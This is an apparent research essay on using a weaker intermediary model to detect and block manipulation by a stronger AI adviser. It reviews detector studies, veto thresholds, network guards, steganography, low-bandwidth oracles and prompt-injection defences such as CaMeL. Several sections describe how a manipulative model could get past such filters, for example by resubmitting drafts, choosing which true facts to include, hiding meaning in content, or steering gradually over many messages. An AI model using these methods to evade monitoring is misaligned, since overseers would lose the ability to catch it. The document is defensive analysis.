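In 18,000 simulated conversations about 15 propositions, a manipulative adviser alone moved simulated users 19 to 27 points away from the better-supported side. Adding an honest answer removed 30% to 71% of that effect in all but one combination of models, where it reversed the effect. When the adviser was honest, adding the answer left the adviser's helpful effect at 95% to 127% of its original size.

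The effect varied widely by topic. In one combination, the honest answer turned a 29-point move in the wrong direction on water fluoridation into a 20-point move in the right one. It reduced the manipulation by only 6% on the health effects of 5G masts, where the evidence is also fairly clear, and by 1% on economic sanctions. On sanctions, even an honest adviser moved simulated users away from the side that Chandler had marked as correct, so the models' own answer may have differed from Chandler's.

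The comparing model caught at least 94% of the manipulative advisers, but its accuracy figures imply that it also wrongly flagged honest advisers as manipulative in about 8% of cases in the best combination and 78% in the worst. Two of the combinations differed only in the comparing model, and changing it cut false alarms from 78% to about 21%.

*TruthBot* is weak evidence that a weaker model could work as an intermediary, because the honest model was never smaller than the manipulative one and gave a second opinion instead of filtering the manipulative model's output.

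#### Comparing fact by fact

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper, suggests a better way to compare how well models catch falsehoods and omissions. The researchers took AI-written notes of medical consultations, removed a fact from some, and added or altered one in others. A model then read the transcript of each consultation and scored both the original note and the changed one. With ordinary judging prompts, it gave the lower score to the note with added or altered content in 79% to 94% of pairs (counting ties as half). For notes with a missing fact, the figure was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance.

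Rewording the instructions and asking several times helped only slightly. A model did better when it first listed the important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then checked whether the note included each one. This replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with specific questions, such as whether the note mentions the patient's allergy to an antibiotic.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
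|---|---|---|
| Best scored judge among the ordinary designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check within one longer prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The best method still missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. Both of the better methods failed when the note mentioned the missing fact in passing elsewhere. Fox and Markham's team works at Composo, which sells AI evaluation. A doctor on the team judged some of the results, but did not know which method had produced each verdict.

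Human review is also unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and a similar share of the factual errors. People may therefore not share the models' particular difficulty in noticing omissions.

For the supplier message, the intermediary would list what the files show about each supplier and mark which facts matter to a buyer with hot-water pumps. It would then look for each fact in the message. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight kinds of omission in news, which could serve as prompts for the list. Omitting the returns data would fit at least two of them, missing comparisons and understated risks.

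A model's size may matter less when the full source is available. In *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a specially trained model with 8 billion parameters matched or beat a general one with 235 billion at finding and correcting misleading omissions in news previews. Both models could compare the preview with the full article, so neither had to find the missing facts elsewhere. Without a full source, the intermediary could look for the missing fact in other accounts of the same subject. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a system that compares a news article with other coverage and writes out what the article leaves unsaid. Other buyers' reviews might similarly reveal a problem with A's seals.

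The independent answer doesn't help if both models make the same mistake. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a comparison of 71 models in which, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. A difference between the answers is also hard to interpret, because the strong model may have left out a fact to mislead the manager or because the fact didn't matter. A weaker model that treats every difference as manipulation would also restore details that the strong model was right to leave out.

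### The checks on the supplier message

Suppose the intermediary has both suppliers' files, can contact outside firms and knows that the manager's pumps move hot water.

| Part of the message | Checking claims | Questioning the strong model | Independent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, delivery, experience | Confirms them | Confirms them, if the strong model cites the files | Includes them |
| The audit | Finds no support | Exposes it, if the named auditor denies it or the strong model can't name one | Doesn't mention it, which is a reason to check |
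| "An offer like this won't last" | Passes as literally true | Asks for the closing date and checks the terms | Gives the closing date |
| Silence about hot water | Misses it | Finds it only with the right question | Finds it, if the list of facts includes the returns data |

Together, the checks would let the intermediary send something like this:

> A charges 6% less per seal than B and delivers in four days instead of nine. It has made pump seals for twelve years. Its offer is open until the end of next month. I found no record of a safety audit at its factory. In the returns data, A's seals failed in hot water three times as often as B's.

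This message contains more information than a summary would, and it gives the manager a good reason to choose B. But the message depends on the returns data stating the failure rate outright. Suppose instead that the files held only a technical sheet naming the rubber in each supplier's seals, and the strong model knew that A's rubber hardens above 80°C. A weaker model could read the same sheet, miss the significance of the rubber and write an independent answer that also recommends A. It would then compare the two answers and find nothing missing.

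## When should the intermediary block a message, and how often will it be wrong?

An intermediary that checks a message can correct only the problems it finds. It can veto a message it judges to be probably manipulative, withholding all of it, without identifying the false claim or the missing fact. Blocking the supplier message would stop the manager from reading about the invented audit and from concluding that nothing in the files counts against A's seals. The manager would also miss the true prices and delivery times.

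### How a veto works

The intermediary reads each message together with the conversation so far and scores it from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that manipulation is more likely. It blocks every message that scores at or above a threshold set by the designer, perhaps 0.9. Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek (2024), in *Resistance Against Manipulative AI*, proposed an early version, a classifier called a "Manipulation Fuse" that monitors a model's replies.

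After blocking a message, the intermediary can tell the manager that it has done so or ask the strong model for another answer. Asking again adds only a short wait for the manager, but it gives the strong model another chance to get past the filter. If the intermediary catches 80% of manipulative drafts and the strong model may submit three, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, assuming the three judgements are independent. The chance for a single draft is 20%. A strong model that learns why its drafts failed would do better, so the intermediary should allow few attempts and not disclose its reasons.

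A second, lower threshold allows a milder response. The intermediary might block messages that score above 0.9 and paraphrase or fact-check those between 0.5 and 0.9.

The intermediary can also send a blocked message to a person, preferably someone with no part in the decision. But human reviewers can be misled too. Wilczyński and his co-authors ran a quiz game in which an AI offered hints, some deliberately misleading. Players followed 459 of the 1,373 misleading hints, about a third. Those who had seen a larger share of truthful hints were worse at rejecting the misleading ones. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms might likewise get used to approving messages.

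### How well models recognise persuasion

The intermediary's score is only useful if it separates manipulative messages from harmless ones. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 AI-written persuasive texts in six languages. They started from texts that people had labelled as persuasive or not. The English ones came from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and arguments on Reddit.

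Four models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.0 Flash) produced new versions of each persuasive text by paraphrasing it, making its persuasion subtler or stronger, or writing a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary. The same four models then classified each text as persuasive or not, without being given examples.

The table shows the judges' F1 scores on the news texts. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged texts that are persuasive and recall is the share of persuasive texts that the judge flags. A perfect judge scores 1.

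| Judge | Human-written | Paraphrased | Subtler | Stronger | From a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Across all three English sources, making the persuasion subtler lowered F1 by about 20% on average. The other five languages showed the same pattern.

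Even the better scores on subtle texts are poor. Half the texts in each test were persuasive, so a judge that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. No judge beat that F1 on the subtle texts from any of the English sources. On the Reddit arguments, the judges hardly beat it even with the human originals. A newer model might do better, but size alone did not help, since Gemma did better on the subtle texts than the much larger Llama.

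The subtle versions used more plain statements and more hedging words such as "might". A neutral paraphrase has a similar style, so an intermediary that paraphrases a message before scoring it could remove the evidence it needs. It should score the original instead. The study did not measure whether the subtle versions still changed readers' minds. Persuasion is also broader than manipulation, so a judge that recognised persuasion perfectly could still block honest arguments.

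### Detectors trained for the task

A small model trained on examples can look much better. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 844 news articles to recognise propaganda. It reached an F1 of 0.98 on test articles. They also trained six detectors to find techniques such as name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear in single sentences. These detectors had an average F1 of 0.82. To limit false alarms, they counted a technique as present only when its detector gave a probability of at least 0.90.

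The propaganda detector was less reliable on texts from new writers. When the researchers told three language models to write articles without propaganda, the detector flagged none of GPT-4o's articles, 14.4% of Llama 3.1's and 24.5% of Mistral Small 3's. Some of these flags may have been correct, because the flagged Llama articles contained more propaganda techniques than the others. Still, an intermediary that performs well with one strong model may perform much worse when that model is replaced.

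The technique detectors often reacted to words regardless of context. They flagged a report that football fans had called a goalkeeper "useless" and a remark that sugar prices were "languishing". A detector like this might flag an honest message telling the purchasing manager to shut down a pump at once because its seal is failing. Losing such a warning would do the reader more harm than losing most other harmless messages.

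The study also suggests why blocking may be easier than editing. F1 was only 0.30 for finding the exact phrase that used a technique, so an intermediary might detect that a sentence is suspicious without being able to identify which words to remove.

### Manipulation in real conversations

The most informative recent test for manipulation uses real conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) collected 2,123 of them from Reddit screenshots and had 20 models assign each one to a category of harm or to "no harm". Manipulation was the hardest category. The best precision was 75%, from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Some of its mistakes may matter little for a veto, because labelling a "control" conversation as manipulation counts as an error even though a filter should probably block that conversation too.

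The false alarm rate, the share of harmless conversations that a model labelled harmful, ranged from 3% for a small Qwen model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3. It was 26% for GPT-5.4 and 23% for Claude Opus 4.6. The small Qwen model classified only 53% of all the conversations correctly, so its false alarm rate was probably low partly because it missed harm.

These rates overstate how often ordinary messages would be wrongly flagged. Ren and colleagues chose conversations that at least four of six screening models had flagged as unsafe, so even the harmless ones looked suspicious. But over-flagging is an old problem. In *MentalManip* (2024), a benchmark of film dialogues, Llama-2-13B labelled nearly every dialogue manipulative.

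### Scoring tactics or scoring effects

A detector can identify tactics correctly and still block the wrong messages. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. They then scored the conversations with prompts from four earlier detection projects and compared the scores with how much people's beliefs had changed.

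Nearly all the scores were unrelated to the size of the change. The strongest correlation, 0.14, came from a general rating of persuasiveness. Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change directly, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But the best models' predictions were off by about 14 points on average, when the average change was only about 16.

A filter based on predicted effects could also block good advice, because good advice changes people's minds too. An intermediary probably needs to score both how much a message is likely to influence the reader and whether it does so unfairly.

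The intermediary could also set different thresholds for different tactics. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models advise a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios and rated the intensity of 15 manipulation strategies. Sycophantic feedback was among the most common. Fabrication and false claims of authority were rare, but the simulated user's resistance fell much faster as they became more intense. If people respond the same way, the intermediary should need less evidence to block a suspected invented audit than suspected flattery. It is far from certain that they do, because GPT-4o both played the user and judged the results.

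### When most messages are harmless

Suppose the strong model sends 10,000 messages and 1% of them are manipulative. The intermediary blocks 80% of the manipulative messages and 5% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 80 manipulative messages, misses 20, and blocks 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 575 blocked messages, or about 14%, are manipulative.

Raising the threshold makes each block more reliable but lets more manipulation through. The table shows the trade-off for an intermediary of the same skill, assuming that the scores of harmless and manipulative messages follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages about 2.5 standard deviations apart.

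| Threshold | Manipulative messages blocked | Manipulative messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 1,980 | 5% |
| As in the example | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| High | 56 | 44 | 99 | 36% |
| Very high | 27 | 73 | 10 | 73% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At the example's threshold, blocking the flagged messages is better than blocking nothing if a manipulative message does more than about six times as much harm as a wrongful block (495 ÷ 80). Moving to the high threshold lets through 396 more harmless messages and 24 more manipulative ones, which is an improvement unless a manipulative message does more than about 17 times as much harm as a wrongful block. It therefore makes sense to set a lower threshold for a message about a large contract than for one about office stationery.

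A second check can help more than a higher threshold. If a different checker with the same error rates reviewed the 575 flagged messages, it would confirm 64 manipulative ones and about 25 harmless ones, so 72% of the blocks would be correct. The very high threshold is about as reliable but catches only 27 manipulative messages. However, this calculation assumes that the two checkers make unrelated mistakes, which would not be true of two language models that both react to words like "useless".

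When manipulation is rare, a detector can be much less reliable than its published scores suggest. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on simulated conversations, most of which were manipulative by design. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 87% and a recall of 96%, and a much smaller trained model came close, at 79% and 83%. If about 70% of the conversations were manipulative, as the paper's breakdown roughly implies, Gemini flagged about a third of the harmless ones. If its error rates stayed the same but only 1% of conversations were manipulative, about 3% of its flags would be correct. Contro and colleagues warn that false alarms would probably outnumber correct detections in large-scale monitoring.

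In some products, manipulation is common enough to remove most of this problem. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps replied when users said goodbye. Across five apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or fear of missing out. The figure ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, and a sixth app, Flourish, had none. With the example's error rates, about 71% of blocks would be right on Chai and 96% on PolyBuzz, while every block on Flourish would be a mistake.

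A strong model with aims of its own could choose how often to manipulate. If it did so only in the one message in 10,000 that mattered most to its aims, the intermediary would still have an 80% chance of blocking that message. But it would also block about 500 harmless ones, so anyone reviewing a blocked message would have good reason to expect a false alarm.

### Influence spread over many messages

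Suppose that for three months the strong model mentions supplier A's quick deliveries whenever the manager asks about schedules, and supplier B's one late shipment whenever the manager asks about risk. Each statement is true and would get a low score. By the time the manager asks which supplier to choose, answering "A" with no argument may be enough to persuade them.

An intermediary that judges one message at a time cannot detect this pattern. Jose and colleagues left repetition out of their list of techniques because their detectors read one sentence at a time. A persuader can also vary its methods. Smith and colleagues instructed their persuader to use at most one tactic per reply, drop any tactic after three uses and back off when the person resisted. In conversations of seven to ten messages, it still changed the beliefs of people who saw no warnings.

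Blocking a whole conversation after a single flag would not work. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each message, and independent errors, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has a 64% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95²⁰). The intermediary has to combine weak evidence from several messages instead. The interface that Smith and colleagues designed does something similar for the user by summarizing how many replies used a tactic and which hidden aim each one served. An intermediary would have to infer the tactics and aims from the text alone.

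The intermediary could also check whether the strong model recommends one supplier too often. If an honest adviser would favour supplier A in half of all close decisions and the strong model favours A in 60%, the standard sample-size formula gives about 190 close decisions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the strong model favours A in 75%, about 30 are enough. One manager might take years to make 190 such decisions, so the intermediary would need to combine records from many users. Even then, it would not detect a strong model that steers only one of them. The intermediary must also be able to tell which decisions are close, or it will mistake justified recommendations of a better supplier for bias.

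The benchmarks say little about influence over months. The Replika conversations averaged seven messages, and those in *CogManip* lasted four turns.

### Could a filter tell manipulation from ordinary argument?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether a filter could make this distinction at all. Optimists argue that if the strong model chooses a message because it will lead the manager to pick A for bad reasons, it must be able to predict that effect. They conclude that a filter with the same ability and information could make the same prediction, then warn the manager or withhold the message.

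Sceptics ask how the filter would handle an AI instructed to win someone over to an ideology through a long series of friendly conversations, while keeping the risk of detection low. Each message could have come from an honest friend. The filter could predict what such a friend would say and flag anything unusual, but honest people sometimes change their minds in unexpected directions. If filters flagged them for it, moral and political debate would come to depend on the filters' predictions of what people would think.

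The optimists reply that the filter should judge the effect of a message instead of the speaker's honesty. If a message contains a false claim or invites a false conclusion, the filter can explain the error. If it contains a threat, the filter can help the reader follow their preferred policy for dealing with threats. For the sceptics, the hardest case is an argument about what is right or valuable, with a flaw that neither the reader nor the filter can find.

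Optimists answer that case with an argument from probability theory. Suppose the filter estimates what the reader would conclude after careful reflection, and it has all the information the persuader has, including the fact that the persuader chose this message. Then the persuader can't predict which way the message will move the filter's estimate. If it could, the filter could have made the same prediction and already adjusted its estimate.

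The problem is harder when a persuader drafts several natural replies and sends the one that most favours its conclusion, as some of Hackenburg's models did. The filter can detect that the reply favours A, but without the rejected drafts it can't determine whether that resulted from selection or chance. The optimists expect selection to become detectable over many replies, because the errors will keep favouring the same side. They accept that the filter may still confuse selection with good evidence when the right answer depends on facts that other people have but the reader and filter lack.

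An intermediary could try to replace the missing drafts by writing 11 answers of its own from the suppliers' files. It could then rank all 12 answers, including the strong model's, by how strongly they favour A. If the strong model's answer were just another honest draft, it would come first one time in 12, and three times in a row about once in 1,728. But its answer would also keep coming first if the strong model had correctly found an advantage in A that the intermediary missed.

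The optimists assume a filter about as capable as the persuader, but the intermediary is weaker by design. Besides filtering, they suggest making senders legally liable for manipulation, or having them pay a deposit that they lose if the manipulation is discovered, even long afterwards. That might deter a company that pays to have its seals recommended, but a strong model acting on its own aims may have no deposit to lose.

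## What can be learned from guards between computer networks?

Since the 1980s, governments have put automatic checkers called guards between computer networks. Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep secret and public information on separate networks, but people on one often need to send something to the other. A guard inspects or rebuilds each message and passes on only what a written policy allows. It occupies the same position as the intermediary model and is usually far simpler than the systems on either side, so the history of guards shows when a simple component can control a complicated one.

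### What a guard checks

According to NIST, the US standards agency, a firewall "limits access between networks in accordance with local security policy". It mainly controls which machines may connect, while a guard also examines the content they send.

Suppose an officer on a secret network emails a colleague on a public one. The guard might check that the officer has authority to release material, that the message is labelled "unclassified", and that it is plain text with no attachments. It might also check the message against a "dirty word list", which the US Committee on National Security Systems glossary defines as a list of words unacceptable for transmission. A second list of harmless words can prevent "secretary" from triggering the rule against "secret". The encyclopedia article *Cross-domain solution* describes policies that also require a person to examine, redact and approve sensitive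 documents before release.

The word list most resembles the manipulation detectors that react to words like "useless", and it has a similar weakness. An officer can describe a secret operation without using any listed word. Checks on labels and formats are more reliable because software can do them without understanding the message.

### Design rules that carry over

A guard should accept only formats it knows, because a guard that only blocks known threats lets new ones through. Waterfall Security's *Cross-Domain Solutions* (2025), a guide from a company that sells such equipment, likewise distinguishes filtering out "known bad" content from extracting known good content. An intermediary could accept advice only as a completed form, with fields for the recommended supplier, price, delivery time and experience. The form has no field for the compliment or "sign today", so neither reaches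 the purchasing manager, even if the intermediary would not have recognised them as manipulation. But if the form has a field for safety audits, the false audit still gets through.

Rebuilding a file is safer than inspecting it. Some guards take a file apart and build a new one from only the parts they recognize, which removes malicious code that nobody knew was there. A cruder method turns a document into a plain image of its pages, as a fax machine does.

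A paraphrase rebuilds the wording of a message but copies its claims. The intermediary could rebuild the claims too by asking the strong model only for the record numbers that support its advice, then writing each sentence from the records themselves. The manager would receive the price, delivery time and experience, but not the audit, because the files contain no record of it. The strong model would still choose which records to cite, so it could leave out the returns data.

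The checker should also be simple enough to verify. In a 1972 study for the US government, James Anderson concluded that security should rest on mechanisms that people can analyse completely and that rarely change. No language model meets that standard. Tests can show that an intermediary usually stops false claims, but nobody can inspect its billions of parameters and prove that it always will. Ordinary software around the intermediary can guarantee narrower properties, for example that every message goes through it, that no reply exceeds 60 words and that every cited record exists.

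Finally, a guard has to control what flows in both directions. A link that carries data only one way is the easiest to secure, but the sender usually needs confirmation that the data arrived, and the timing of confirmations can carry information back. To limit this, the US Naval Research Laboratory built the Pump, a device that moves data from a less secret network to a more secret one and randomises the timing of confirmations. The manager sends the strong model much more than confirmations, including questions, objections and requests for a new draft, which all help the model learn what persuades the manager and what gets past the intermediary.

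### Leaks through a channel that has to stay open

The computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to its owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three categories:

- Storage, such as a file that the owner can read later.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill for using the program.
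- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. A program could alternate between heavy and light use of the machine while another program measures the slowdowns. With suitable coding, even a very small effect can carry a message reliably.

The bill is the closest equivalent to an AI's answer, because both must reach a recipient. A program can encode data in the amount charged. Restricting the form of bills reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To eliminate it, Lampson proposed letting the customer determine the bill, as a company does with a purchase order, and letting the service accept or refuse the job. This solution does not work for advice, because a manager who determined the answer in advance would learn nothing from it.

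Closing covert channels can take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested limiting their capacity as a less demanding alternative. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that the other two kinds of leak could be closed with little overhead, but closing covert channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably. The US Department of Defense later adopted a target of about one bit per second. At that rate, a ten-megabyte satellite photograph would take about two and a half years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes. A capacity limit therefore gives little protection to short, valuable secrets.

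### What a filter cannot remove without changing the meaning

Steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking ones, offers a closer parallel to paraphrasing. In its standard problem, two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) distinguishes a passive warden, who only looks for hidden messages, from an active one, who alters the letters to destroy them. It gives the example of a postal censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The original wording had apparently carried a hidden message, which the censor destroyed without having to decipher it.

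A prisoner could also hide a message by computing a 0 or 1 from each sentence and rewriting those that give the wrong digit, about half of them. Paraphrasing the letter would scramble the digits. Anderson and Petitcolas conclude that an active warden can replace the hidden message with noise if the warden understands the communication as well as the prisoners do and the hidden information can be separated cleanly from the content the letter has to keep.

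The prisoners can defeat such a warden by putting the message in the content itself. In *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden*, Craver (1998) calls this a supraliminal channel, in which the warden can see the information but cannot modify it. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a short story in which the places mentioned, and their order, carry the message. An author can tie the places so closely to the plot that changing them would mean rewriting the story. In *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, Craver, Li and Yu note that an image's subject can also carry a very short message that survives a great deal of added noise.

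A corresponding argument applies to persuasion. Suppose a filter may replace a message only with another that has the same meaning. If the message's effect on the reader depends only on its meaning, the filter cannot change that effect. If wording also matters, the filter can change only the part of the effect that comes from wording. This follows from the definitions and does not depend on Craver's construction, which a later paper, *Public Key Steganography*, describes as resting on heuristic arguments. Experiments on rewritten propaganda suggest that wording accounts for the smaller part of the effect.

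A strong model can also convey a message through its choice of which true facts to include. Suppose a manager is choosing between suppliers A and B, whose files contain ten relevant facts, and the model's reply has room for three. The model can choose among 120 sets of facts, some of which favour A and some B, and a faithful paraphrase preserves whichever set it chose. *Supraliminal Audio Steganography* (Crawford and Aycock, 2009) points out that channels in the meaning of a message often carry too little information for much more than exchanging encryption keys. That would seriously limit prisoners who need to send an escape plan, but a strong model needs to convey very little to steer the manager towards A.

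A sender can hide information without altering any text. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford) describes a method in which the sender draws ordinary messages and sends one that happens to encode the right bits. A persuader makes a similar selection when it writes several drafts and sends the most effective one.

### How much a short answer can carry

A filter that cannot remove manipulation carried by a message's meaning can still limit how much the message conveys. A choice among *n* possible answers carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among eight carries at most 3. In the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the unrestricted AI persuaders averaged 294 words per message, or about 1,700 characters. A common estimate for English is roughly one bit per character, since much of any text is predictable from what comes before it, so a message of that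 length carries about 1,700 bits.

| What the manager receives | Information (bits) |
|---|---|
| "A" or "B" | 1 |
| One of eight prepared answers | 3 |
| Three facts out of ten, in a fixed order | 6.9 |
| A message of 55 words | About 320 |
| A message of 294 words | About 1,700 |

If the strong model can only choose from eight answers, someone the manager trusts can write and check all of them in advance. The model then cannot add a compliment, invent an audit or adapt its argument to the manager. If it can send 1,700 bits, the number of possible messages has more than 500 digits, and nobody can check them all.

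But limiting the number of bits does not limit the harm. The choice between suppliers A and B carries one bit, and a manager who follows the wrong recommendation gets seals that fail three times as often in hot water. A bare "A" could even be harder to resist than the original message, which at least mentions an audit that the manager could ask about. Repeated answers can also carry much more information. Twenty 3-bit answers carry 60 bits in total, enough to distinguish about a billion billion different messages.

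A short list gives the most protection when every option on it is acceptable. The manager could test seals from several suppliers in hot water and let the strong model choose only among those that pass. A biased choice might still cost the company some money, but no seal that failed the tests would go into the pumps. Most of the protection would come from the tests, and the strong model would have less to contribute.

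### Oracles that choose from a list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) develops this idea for an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and that it will give that answer if it can. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. The designers could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

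The oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer. If the oracle also worked toward later rewards, it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Two oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose designers trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. If each of two oracles supplies half the answer, together they may send a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Advice about seals can rarely be split this way, because the manager may not find out whether a recommendation was good until the seals have been in use for a year.

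Some answers also become true because people act on them. If an oracle names a share likely to rise, investors may buy it and push up its price. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that an oracle with much freedom in phrasing may choose the wording that makes its prediction come true. An intermediary that puts every answer in a standard form removes that freedom, but the oracle still chooses which answer to give. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

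When the quality of a choice is hard to judge, they suggest comparing it with a random one. A funder looking for a promising research project could support both the oracle's choice and a randomly picked project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Similarly, the manager could order trial batches from the recommended supplier and a randomly chosen one.

Another design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for influencing readers. Software occasionally hides an answer from everyone and scores it against what happens, and only those hidden answers earn a reward. They tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the result, so a company that would have earned 6 without a published prediction earned 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The network's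 error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody read them.

The reward schemes assume that the oracle pursues only the reward its designers set, but a strong model may have acquired other aims in training. A fixed list of answers still limits what such a model can express, because ordinary software enforces the list.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

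Designers of AI assistants face a related problem called prompt injection. An assistant that reads email may find a message with instructions to forward the user's files to a stranger, and it may obey. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, such as sending email, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, connects them.

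If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as VAR1 and tells the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then asks for a summary of VAR1, the quarantined model writes it, and the controller stores it as VAR2. The privileged model can tell the controller to display VAR2 without reading the summary itself. Willison allows one exception, which is when the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the output is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed this kind of low-bandwidth answer.

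To use this pattern against manipulation, a designer would quarantine the strong model, because its output is the untrusted text, and have the weaker model plan the work and control the tools. This would protect the software, but the user would still read the strong model's output (VAR2) and be exposed to any manipulation in it. Willison warns that a hostile text could persuade users to copy their private data onto a website, and notes that these models are best at producing convincing language.

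#### Tracking where each value came from

The two-model pattern also has a technical flaw, which Google DeepMind's CaMeL system addresses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks to send Bob a document, using the email address in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. A hostile instruction in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, and the correct plan then sends the document to the attacker.

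CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. Bob's address came from the notes, so unless it is already on a trusted list, the system can refuse to send the document or ask the user first.

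CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants can complete tasks while resisting prompt injection, but they did not consider the wider problem solved. Users have to write and maintain the policies, and people constantly asked for approval may start agreeing to everything. Willison still found CaMeL more promising than defenses that use one model to detect attacks on another. He argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails as security because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

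Later work tries to strengthen these guarantees. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a small formal language that can model CaMeL, that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. A practical system may not provide this guarantee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that several Python features make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

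CaMeL also checks each tool call separately, so it cannot easily enforce a rule about a whole task. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a security team that must resolve or escalate every incident before finishing. Their system translates the plan into a diagram of its possible steps and checks every path against such rules before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, the system shows that path to the planning model, which can repair the plan. The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops. A purchasing assistant could use it to require that someone look up the returns data before any order goes out.

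All these designs gain security by limiting what the assistant can do. A 2025 paper on design patterns for such assistants, quoted by Conffab, states these limits explicitly and argues that general-purpose assistants built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. This probably applies to assistants that give advice in free text, since that task is about as general as any.

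### Removing personal details from the question

An intermediary can also filter what the manager sends to the strong model. Suppose the manager writes:

> I'm new here and my boss is still furious about last month's breakdown. I can't afford another mistake. Who should we buy hot-water pump seals from, A or B?

The intermediary could send the strong model only the question "Which supplier is better for hot-water pump seals, A or B?" The strong model would then have less information it could use to flatter or frighten the manager, and the paraphrase would also hide the manager's writing style. The intermediary must keep "hot-water", because without it even an honest model might recommend the wrong seals. In medicine or law, the answer often depends on personal details, so the intermediary can remove less.

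Personal details added little to ordinary political persuasion, so this filter would matter mainly against a model that studies one person over months. Filtering each question separately may not be enough to stop such a model. Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when they release satellite photographs. Each photo may be harmless on its own, but together they show what the satellites can do and what the agency has been watching. A hundred filtered questions could likewise show what the manager worries about. The intermediary could ask each question in a new conversation so that the strong model cannot connect them, but the intermediary would then have to include any background needed for the answer.

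CaMeL's division of labour could also protect privacy. Reading data is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model could read private documents on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the larger planning model would then see the request but not the documents. This does not help if the planning model has to read the documents to give good advice.

### Where the comparison breaks down

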